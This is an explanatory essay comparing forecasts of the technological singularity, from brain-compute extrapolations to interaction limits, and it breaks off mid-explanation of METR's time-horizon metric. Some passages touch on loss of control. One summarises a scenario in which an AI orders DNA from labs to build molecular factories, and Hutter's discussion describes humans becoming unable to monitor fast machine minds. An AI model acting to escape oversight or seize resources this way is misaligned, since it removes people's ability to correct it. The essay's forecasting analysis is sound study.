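# Is the technological singularity near? Forecasts from hardware trends and forecasts from limits on interaction with the world

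## What the singularity is and what would count as near

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that people can no longer follow or predict it. Most versions of the idea begin with artificial intelligence (AI) that helps build its own successors by doing AI research. For decades the singularity was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians and in science fiction, but by 2026 the heads of AI companies were discussing it too. In July of that year, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026).

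Forecasters who expect a singularity soon mostly extend trends in computing power or in what AI systems can do. Those who doubt the early dates mostly point to things that faster computers do not speed up much, such as drug trials or factory construction. The two groups disagree partly about evidence, but a surprising amount of the disagreement comes from people putting dates on different events.

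### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The statistician I. J. Good gave the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote this claim often leave out the condition.

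Good's argument leaves out how much better each generation is and how long it takes to arrive. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) focuses on the first of these, asking how much further improvement an AI gets from using its abilities to improve itself. If the returns shrink quickly, improvement stalls. If they stay near break-even, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. An explosion requires returns well above break-even.

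Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple starting case, not as an argument by analogy. Still, the same arithmetic applies to any process whose output produces more output. With the same gain per generation, changing the time between generations can change the speed of growth a thousandfold.

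Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects to an earlier step, arguing that being good at a task differs from being able to improve one's own ability at it. The deep learning systems of the time had learned to recognise speech without improving deep learning. This objection was fair in 2016 but is now out of date. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from a report by the evaluation group METR that AI already speeds up progress at the AI company Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. This estimate does not show how far such a speedup can lead to further speedups.

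Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word "singularity" in conversation for the ever faster progress of technology in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) narrowed it to the arrival of intelligence greater than human, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Without such intelligence, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches. He expected a break because machines would speed up trial and error. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test them, while people can run what-ifs in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the what-ifs faster still. Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, largely because of the trend in computer hardware.

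Other writers use the word more loosely or more strictly. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) takes its core sense to be Good's loop, whether or not anything goes to infinity. Yudkowsky distinguishes that loop from a general economic speedup. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy that runs copies of scanned human brains as software, where output doubles within months even though nobody is smarter than a human.

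### Infinite change and merely fast change

In mathematics, a quantity that grows to infinity at a finite time has a singularity at that time. Walsh contrasts two functions of time, t. The function 1/(1 − t) reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and has no finite value at t = 1. This growth is called hyperbolic, and its percentage rate rises in proportion to the quantity. The function 2ᵗ grows exponentially. It doubles with every unit of time, so its percentage growth rate is constant, and it is finite at every t. Walsh notes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

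*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), however, retells an argument for the hyperbolic kind that goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. The paper defines a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by researchers, and the researchers are programs that run on the computers they are improving. Two years of their work takes two calendar years at first, then one year, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

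That sum works only if everything in a round speeds up along with the chips. Suppose six months of each round go to work that doesn't speed up, such as fitting out a production line. The rounds then last 24 months, 15 months, 10½ months and so on toward a floor of six, and growth no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. It settles at one doubling every six months. Over the first decade this gives about fourteen doublings, a 16,000-fold increase, where the old pace would have given five doublings, or 32-fold. So a fixed delay can rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense while progress remains very fast by any ordinary standard.

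Hutter expects the laws of physics to forbid the infinite version, but thinks a planet's worth of matter turned into the best possible computers would be a reasonable approximation. Gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as waiting times can. Walsh points out that if each generation improves by half as much as the one before, even endless improvements never more than double the starting level.

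Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Hutter imagines a chess program whose strength rises steadily toward 1, which represents perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − strength), the same program's score goes to infinity, although its last few improvements hardly change how it plays. The shape of a curve of test scores is therefore not enough to establish that an intelligence explosion has occurred.

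### Faster minds and better minds

Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion, which is a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Discussions of the singularity often conflate the two. Vinge had made a similar point by asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed.

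To see what speed buys, Hutter takes an agent and its surroundings separately.

- Speed up both equally, and nothing about their interaction changes. Without an outside clock nobody could tell.
- Speed up only the surroundings, and the agent receives more information for each action but has less time to think it over.
- Speed up only the agent, and the world seems to slow down. The agent can reflect longer on each observation and should make better decisions, but it is starved of new observations.

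An AI on faster chips is closest to the last of these. Hutter says there might be a limit to how much an agent can do with limited information, but admits that this is much less clear than the limit on how much information an agent with limited computing power can use. Forecasts of an interaction limit take this tentative idea further. They predict a ceiling on progress set by how much and how quickly a system can learn by acting in the world and observing the results.

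To ordinary people watching from outside, a speed explosion would first make the machines' affairs too fast to follow live. People could record them and play the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind, until the recorders could no longer keep up. After that they could monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. If the minds inside were merely fast, or only a little more intelligent than people, outsiders could understand the slowed recordings for as long as they could make them. An intelligence explosion would be harder to recognise. Outsiders might notice intelligence rising up to a point, but Hutter doubts that they could still recognise what they saw as intelligence beyond it, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise.

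Outsiders would have cruder evidence. Factories would have to make the additional computers, so outsiders would see a "massive but incomprehensible transformation of matter", and if the machines kept taking over more matter, people would soon be competing with them for it. Hutter thought an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources was implausible, even with better algorithms. Some forecasters now take this possibility seriously and call it a software intelligence explosion.

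### The events that forecasts date

"When will it happen?" needs an "it". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, separates the time until some AI system has particular capabilities from the time until an impact in the physical world, and both from the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The most careful definitions of the capability milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are the events that matter most for comparing forecasts:

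- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions vary so much that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term. When the AI Futures Project did plot its AGI forecasts in August 2026, it meant Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is narrower. It exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.
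- Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project asks for a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' own lead over the median professional.
- Visible change in the physical economy has no agreed test. One candidate is the time that world output takes to double. Hutter cites Hanson's figures of 900 years for farming societies and 15 years since the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson's suggestion that a month or even a week could come next.

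Only the last of these milestones requires physical activity outside a computer. The formal test for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the ability to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which excludes jobs such as nursing and bricklaying. The gaps between the other milestones matter too. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but the probabilities they give for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so they cannot be compared directly with a forecast that allows for one.

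A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, shows how much forecast dates can depend on the definition. The median answer was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task without help, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation completely. A reader in 2026 could correctly report that the experts put human-level AI about twenty years away, or about ninety. Some of the 69-year gap must come from the wording, since machines that beat people at every task would seem able to take over most occupations, and none of it comes from disagreement about chips or algorithms. Both dates also look late compared with forecasts made in 2026.

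A person can also expect one event and reject the next. Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years in the same article where he argued against a runaway. Altman's claim that the singularity has arrived is easier to defend if the singularity means AI that can improve itself, as in ABC News's account, than if it means the collapse of all previous models, as in Vinge's. By Hutter's strict definition, it will probably never arrive. Even people who use the same test can reach different verdicts, as two South African experts do in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026).

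### The four inputs to progress

Hardware means chips and the electricity and buildings they need. It supplies compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, so a machine that runs at a rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

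Algorithms are the methods by which a system learns and reasons. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute, so forecasters often combine algorithms and compute into "effective compute". Data is the text, images and code the system learns from, along with records of its own attempts, marked as successes or failures.

Sensing and acting covers the instruments, robots, laboratories and human users through which a system tries something in the world and finds out what happened. The key measure is turnaround time, the wait between trying something and learning whether it worked. It may be seconds for a short program, and it is years for a drug trial.

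The inputs overlap. New data about the world comes from sensing and acting, while AI research experiments run mostly on chips, so better hardware makes them faster. People work on all four inputs, and Good's loop amounts to replacing their labour with AI. Models of progress cover some inputs in more detail than others. The 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model tracks compute and research labour in some detail but assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, moved his own dates later partly because data might not keep up.

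### The two arguments, premise by premise

The hardware-trend argument extrapolates growth in computing power, or in capabilities that have risen with it, to a threshold. The premise it depends on most is in italics.

1. The compute available for AI has grown steadily for decades and will keep growing for long enough to matter.
2. *Capability follows compute.* With more compute, and algorithms that improve at something like their usual rate, AI systems become more capable at a predictable pace.
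3. At some level of compute, which forecasters can estimate, AI matches the people who do AI research.
4. From then on AI improves its own successors, and progress accelerates.

If all four premises hold, an intelligence explosion begins roughly when the trend crosses the threshold. The second premise fails if extra compute stops increasing ability. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with more compute, but on realistic learning problems they tend to level off below the best possible performance.

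The interaction-limit argument starts from the other end, with what it takes to change the world.

1. New medicines, machines and industries require knowledge that nobody has yet.
2. *Learning waits on the world.* A system gains such knowledge mainly by trying things and observing the results, and reasoning or simulation can replace only some of the trials.
3. More compute does little to shorten the turnaround time of many of those trials, because cells grow and concrete sets at their own pace.
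4. However fast machines think, then, progress settles near the pace of the slowest trials it cannot do without.

Vinge's picture of machines running what-ifs at enormous speed contradicts the second premise. Yudkowsky's scenario for an explosion does too, though less obviously. In it, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver in seventy-two hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Even with the three-day wait, the scenario is fast because the AI has worked out nearly everything beforehand and needs very few rounds. Whether real problems allow that is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between chip design and medicine.

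The argument from hardware trends and the argument from limits on interaction with the world conflict only when they concern the same event. A Superhuman AI Researcher would do most of its experiments on computers, where interaction limits would slow it least. A forecaster could accept the hardware argument for when that milestone arrives and the interaction argument for when steel output or life expectancy visibly changes.

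## The case from computing hardware: matching the brain

The best-known way of dating machine intelligence starts from the human brain. A forecaster estimates how much calculation the brain does each second, checks how much calculation a fixed sum of money buys now, and extends the price trend until the two meet. The wait is

years = doubling time × log₂(brain ÷ affordable machine)

If affordable machines fall short of the brain by a factor of a thousand, they need about ten doublings to match it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 15 years.

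People usually call the trend Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Strictly, the law is about how many transistors fit on a chip, and Walsh grants that a doubling every two years has described this reasonably well since 1975. Forecasters instead need the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys, which was rising long before there were chips. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that mechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, and that the computation available at a given cost then grew a millionfold by 1980.

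### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs already did a similar job, so he could compare the tissue with the computer instructions needed to do that job.

1. The retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second.
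2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and nobody would use one to do the work of a single person. Moravec therefore estimated when a machine of that power would cost about $1,000, and arrived at the 2020s.

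Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. But this fraction is calculated from the estimate it is supposed to support. If the estimate had been ten times higher, one part in 300 would have sounded plausible too, so the chess comparison adds little to the retina calculation.

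Moravec also attributed AI's slow start to hardware. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers bought cheaper and cheaper machines, so the power available to their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs that could read text and recognise speech soon appeared.

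The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's examples came from fields many AI researchers had avoided because computing power seemed to limit them. Those researchers worked on problems where the limit seemed to be how much a program knew, and faster chips might help little there. The past decade mostly favours Moravec on this point, because large language models acquired their knowledge through heavy computation rather than hand-coding. But they also needed enormous amounts of text, which faster chips don't supply.

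Even where ability rises with computing power, it may rise slowly. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, found that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line over more than thirty years, although the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Moravec reports that ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is about 80 rating points per doubling, though better programs account for some of the gain. This is a reasonable argument against an intelligence explosion, but it weakens the dating method much less, because ratings that rise in a straight line still reach the human level.

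### How far a mistake moves the date

Comparing a retina with a robot's vision program is crude. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly specialised tissue, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He made his own rough estimate based on columns, which are groups of about a hundred neurons. The cortex has around 10⁸ columns, each linked to about 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second on each link, the total is 10¹⁶ signals per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

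A tenfold error in the brain estimate is 3.3 doublings, which at 18 months each moves the date by five years. Sandberg's hundredfold correction moves it by ten. People can therefore disagree widely about the brain and still roughly agree about the date, which is the main reason the method looks robust to those who use it. They can also point out that different ways of estimating the brain's computing power give similar answers. Hutter mentions counts of neurons and synapses, extrapolations from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparisons between speech recognition software and the auditory cortex, and puts the result at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

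Some disagreements are too large for this to help. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assume, so the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every 18 months, it closes a thousandfold gap by 2007 and a ten-billionfold gap by 2042. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least ten thousand times the top of Hutter's range.

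The forecast year also depends on the doubling time. The table below gives the year in which a machine of the same price would match the brain, starting from 500 MIPS in 1998 and counting all operations as equal.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ (Sandberg) | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
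| 10²⁰ (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low end) | 2036 | 2054 | 2073 |

An error in the brain estimate adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, but an error in the doubling time changes the length of every doubling. The effect of a wrong doubling time therefore grows with the number of doublings left before the threshold. For the middle estimate, a doubling time of 24 months instead of 12 puts the date 25 years later.

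None of these dates includes time for writing the software. Vinge expected many false starts in that work and concluded that machines would probably have to become substantially more powerful than the brain before anyone succeeded. On his view, the date when hardware matches the brain is closer to an earliest date than to a best guess.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) expected supercomputers to match this by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. He expected software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation.

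Kurzweil allowed the years between 2020 and 2029 for developing the software. He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. But our understanding of the brain may not improve as fast as the scans do. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* adds that he never measures software progress in years, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

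His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts reconstructs roughly as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so adds 10²⁶ calculations per second each year.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶, at 10¹⁶ each for roughly ten billion people.
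4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, so one year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the last step, the factor of a billion, the singularity. AI Impacts finds no clear reason to wait for that number. If machines equal to all of humanity are produced every year in the early 2030s, that already sounds like a profound change.

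The growth rate is a bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allows about 13 years for them, or five months each. At the yearly doubling he reported in 2005, they would continue into the 2060s. He expected the pace to quicken because cheaper computing attracts more investment, which makes computing cheaper still. His date of 2045 depends heavily on this acceleration.

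Kurzweil keeps both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of the book for Next Big Idea Club, he expects AI to reach human level by 2029. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he expects the singularity around 2045, through interfaces that connect the brain to virtual neurons in the cloud. The summary also updates the price trend. A dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys half a trillion now. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months on average, which is much slower than one every five months.

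Kurzweil may have changed his figure for the brain more than his dates. In an interview with Science Friday, he said that matching people takes "about a trillion calculations per second", which is ten thousand times less than his earlier figure of 10¹⁶. By his own method, a cut that large should move the date when $1,000 buys enough computing 20 years earlier, to more than a decade ago. Perhaps he meant a trillion per dollar, which would be 10¹⁵ for $1,000 and much closer to the earlier figure. If he did mean a trillion in total, the date of 2029 no longer follows from the price of hardware, and something else has caused the delay since $1,000 became enough.

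### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), the physicist Theodore Modis rejects the extrapolation itself, arguing that natural growth is never exponential for long. It follows an S-curve, in which the growth rate depends on both how much has already grown and how much room remains. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply freely at first, but their growth slows as the grass runs out.

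Early on, an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same. When an S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% higher. Modis concludes from American oil production, world population and Moore's law that growth begins to have a serious impact on society when it reaches between 7% and 13% of its eventual ceiling. At most a 14-fold increase would then remain, far too little for a singularity. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow no more than eightfold after 2012, but the largest chips have since passed that limit several times over.

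Modis is right that no exponential lasts forever, but an S-curve looks like an exponential early on, which is a reason to doubt his numbers. If a trend still looks exponential, we can't tell from the data whether its ceiling is ten times higher or a million times higher. His range of 7% to 13% comes from three cases, and one of them, Moore's law, had not reached its ceiling when he wrote.

The history of chips also shows why engineers' warnings are poor evidence of a limit. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles predicting that miniaturisation would soon end. Moravec recalls that research laboratories had already had solutions for years, and that these received funding once the industry needed them. Kurzweil makes a similar point about whole technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve until another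 replaces it. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger one. Kurzweil agrees, but expects the larger curve to flatten only after the singularity. They disagree about whether enough doublings remain to reach the singularity, and the shape of the curve so far cannot settle that.

### When the researchers run on the chips

Moore's law could also fail because progress speeds up. Hutter notes that this follows from the law itself once AI systems do the chip research. In Solomonoff's argument, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so the whole infinite series would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Hutter quotes a version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

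In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the same idea becomes an equation. Let y be the research time that the researchers have lived through, and let s be the speed of their chips. Under Moore's law, with suitable units, s = eʸ. For human researchers, y grows with the calendar. For researchers who run on the chips, y grows at the speed of the chips:

dy/dt = s = eʸ, so y = −ln(C − t)

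This goes to infinity at the finite time C. If the speed rises smoothly during each two-year round instead of jumping at the end, the wait is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years, which is less than the series gives.

Like the series, the equation holds only if every stage of research speeds up together. Yudkowsky therefore assumes that the researchers and everyone else in the economy, including the customers who buy the chips, are software copies of human brains. He also assumes that robotic hands and sensors get faster at the same rate as chips, and that the chips are nowhere near their physical limits. He calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". If sensors and hands turn out to be the bottleneck, he says, their rate of improvement should replace the chips' rate in the equation. His model thus allows for the interaction limit, even though he is a leading proponent of the intelligence explosion.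 He also thought Moore's law was a distraction when forecasting the arrival of AI.

He uses a thought experiment to show the difference between using computers and running on them. If Intel's engineers of 2008 were given the computers of 2018, he would expect little to change. Chips might double every 17 months instead of every 18, because computers aren't what holds the engineers back. But if researchers who are themselves software were given chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would work 64 times faster.

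Solomonoff's own model reaches infinity by a different route. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the machines don't think faster from year to year. They become cheaper, so the same money buys more of them. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers:

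dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys researchers, and more researchers make computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose A so that a human-sized community halves the cost of computing every four years. R = 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to match that whole community. In the model, the community then becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by less than two decades. The date is similarly insensitive to the brain estimates, which is why errors in them look harmless.

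Solomonoff also estimated when the infinity point would arrive. Hardware to match one brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, they would cost $100 million after forty years. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would then bring the infinity point in about 2036. This estimate covered only the hardware. Solomonoff also needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take between one and fifty years.

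He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected a growth factor of at least 100 instead. His second equation is the doubtful one, because it assumes that a community twice as large cuts costs twice as fast, without waiting for factories or experiments.

Each improvement might also be smaller than the last, as in Walsh's example of gains that halve every time. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … does. This is correct, but that sum grows so slowly that it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10. A forecast therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink, and evidence on that has to come from AI research.

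### The fast-thinking dog

The calculations so far equate more computing power with more intelligence. Walsh disputes this using Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster, which he says would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, and Walsh doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

Yampolskiy points out that nobody has tested whether a dog could learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training. He thinks it might, because a dog's brain is a neural network much like a person's. He mentions people who lack most of their brain tissue but have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more general than they look. He also compares the dog to an Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech, though a sufficiently fast one could.

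The processor analogy supports Walsh's argument at least as much as Yampolskiy's. A fast 286 recognises speech only if somebody has given it a speech recognition program, and the dispute is over whether the dog has anything like a chess program. The appeal to thousands of years of training is a better reply to Walsh, because it changes the question from how fast a mind runs to how much it has to learn, which a forecaster can try to estimate.

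### Counting the training as well

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. A transformative AI is one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Older forecasts had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, rather than to train one.

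She draws several possible answers from biology and calls them anchors. The lowest, based on a human lifetime, is the roughly 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in its first 10⁹ seconds (32 years) at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is probably too low, since a newborn's brain already carries the results of evolution. The highest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems along the evolutionary path to humans, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is probably too high because natural selection wasn't directed at producing intelligence.

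Cotra gives the most weight to the anchors in between. These start from an artificial neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and extrapolate from existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. That amount depends strongly on how long the network must act before its performance can be judged, which Cotra allows to range from seconds to years. So turnaround time appears in her model too, as a multiplier on the amount of computing required. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable values in the network on the size of the human genome.

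She then extended three trends. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years until it reaches about 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

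Together, the three trends double the effective size of the largest training run about every nine months. A tenfold error in the amount of training needed therefore moves the date by only two and a half years, or about four once spending reaches its cap. This makes the date even less sensitive to such errors than in the earlier forecasts. But the highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, and covering that range would take more than 40 years even at the faster pace. The median therefore depends largely on which anchor the forecaster trusts. Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP, about a human lifetime of computation, in 2022 without transforming the economy, so that amount was not enough with the methods of the time.

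### Less than one percent by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach a far lower estimate with a method that also includes the brain. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Their demanding definition requires AI to do nearly all valuable work by 2043, including physical work, at or below the cost of a person, which they set at $25 an hour. They list ten conditions and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

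| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
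| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The third row is the one that depends on the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a very high estimate for the brain, and they also expect hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years, or a doubling about every 27 months. They are unsure how closely an AI's needs would match the brain's, and allow for a factor of 10,000 in either direction.

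The result would be low even without the high brain estimate. If the third condition were certain, as if computing were free, the product would rise only to 2.5%. If the five possible derailments were also removed, it would still be under 7%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but defend the result by saying that each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. They may not have adjusted enough for that success. If AI can already do most engineering work cheaply, it should help a great deal with robots and chip factories, so the estimates of 60% and 46% for those steps may be too low. Raising both to 90% triples the total to 1.2%, which is still tiny because the estimates for learning, running costs and derailments haven't changed.

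This forecast and Kurzweil's 2029 therefore differ mostly because they are forecasts of different things. Neither passing a conversational test nor building a Superhuman AI Researcher requires robots or a worldwide construction programme, and an AI company might be willing to pay far more than $25 an hour for such a researcher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that even an undisputed superhuman AGI would not meet their criteria if it were expensive, so their 0.4% is compatible with an early date for AI that can take over AI research.

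## The case from measured AI progress: extending capability trends

Forecasts that start from the brain need an estimate of how much computing power amounts to a human mind, and the estimates differ by a factor of millions. In the past few years, forecasters have avoided this problem because AI systems now do enough recognisable work that researchers can measure it, plot it against time and extend the line. These forecasts still rely on growing computing power to sustain the trend.

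The hard part of extending a capability trend is choosing a scale. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, and once AI systems answer nearly all of them, the benchmark can't measure further progress. It is also unclear how 80% on one benchmark compares with 60% on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses both problems by pooling many benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI system together, so it can rank systems that never took the same tests. But an ECI point has no meaning outside the index, so a forecaster can't tell from a ten-point gain how close a system is to doing AI research.

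The evaluation group METR uses a more familiar unit: how long a task takes a person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and calculated it in four steps.

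1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, which a computer can score automatically. The shortest take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
2. They had skilled professionals do the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks they had to estimate the length instead.
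3. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.
4. For each system they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, is the steepness of the curve. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, the term in brackets is a quarter, so a system with β = 1 has an 80% horizon one quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

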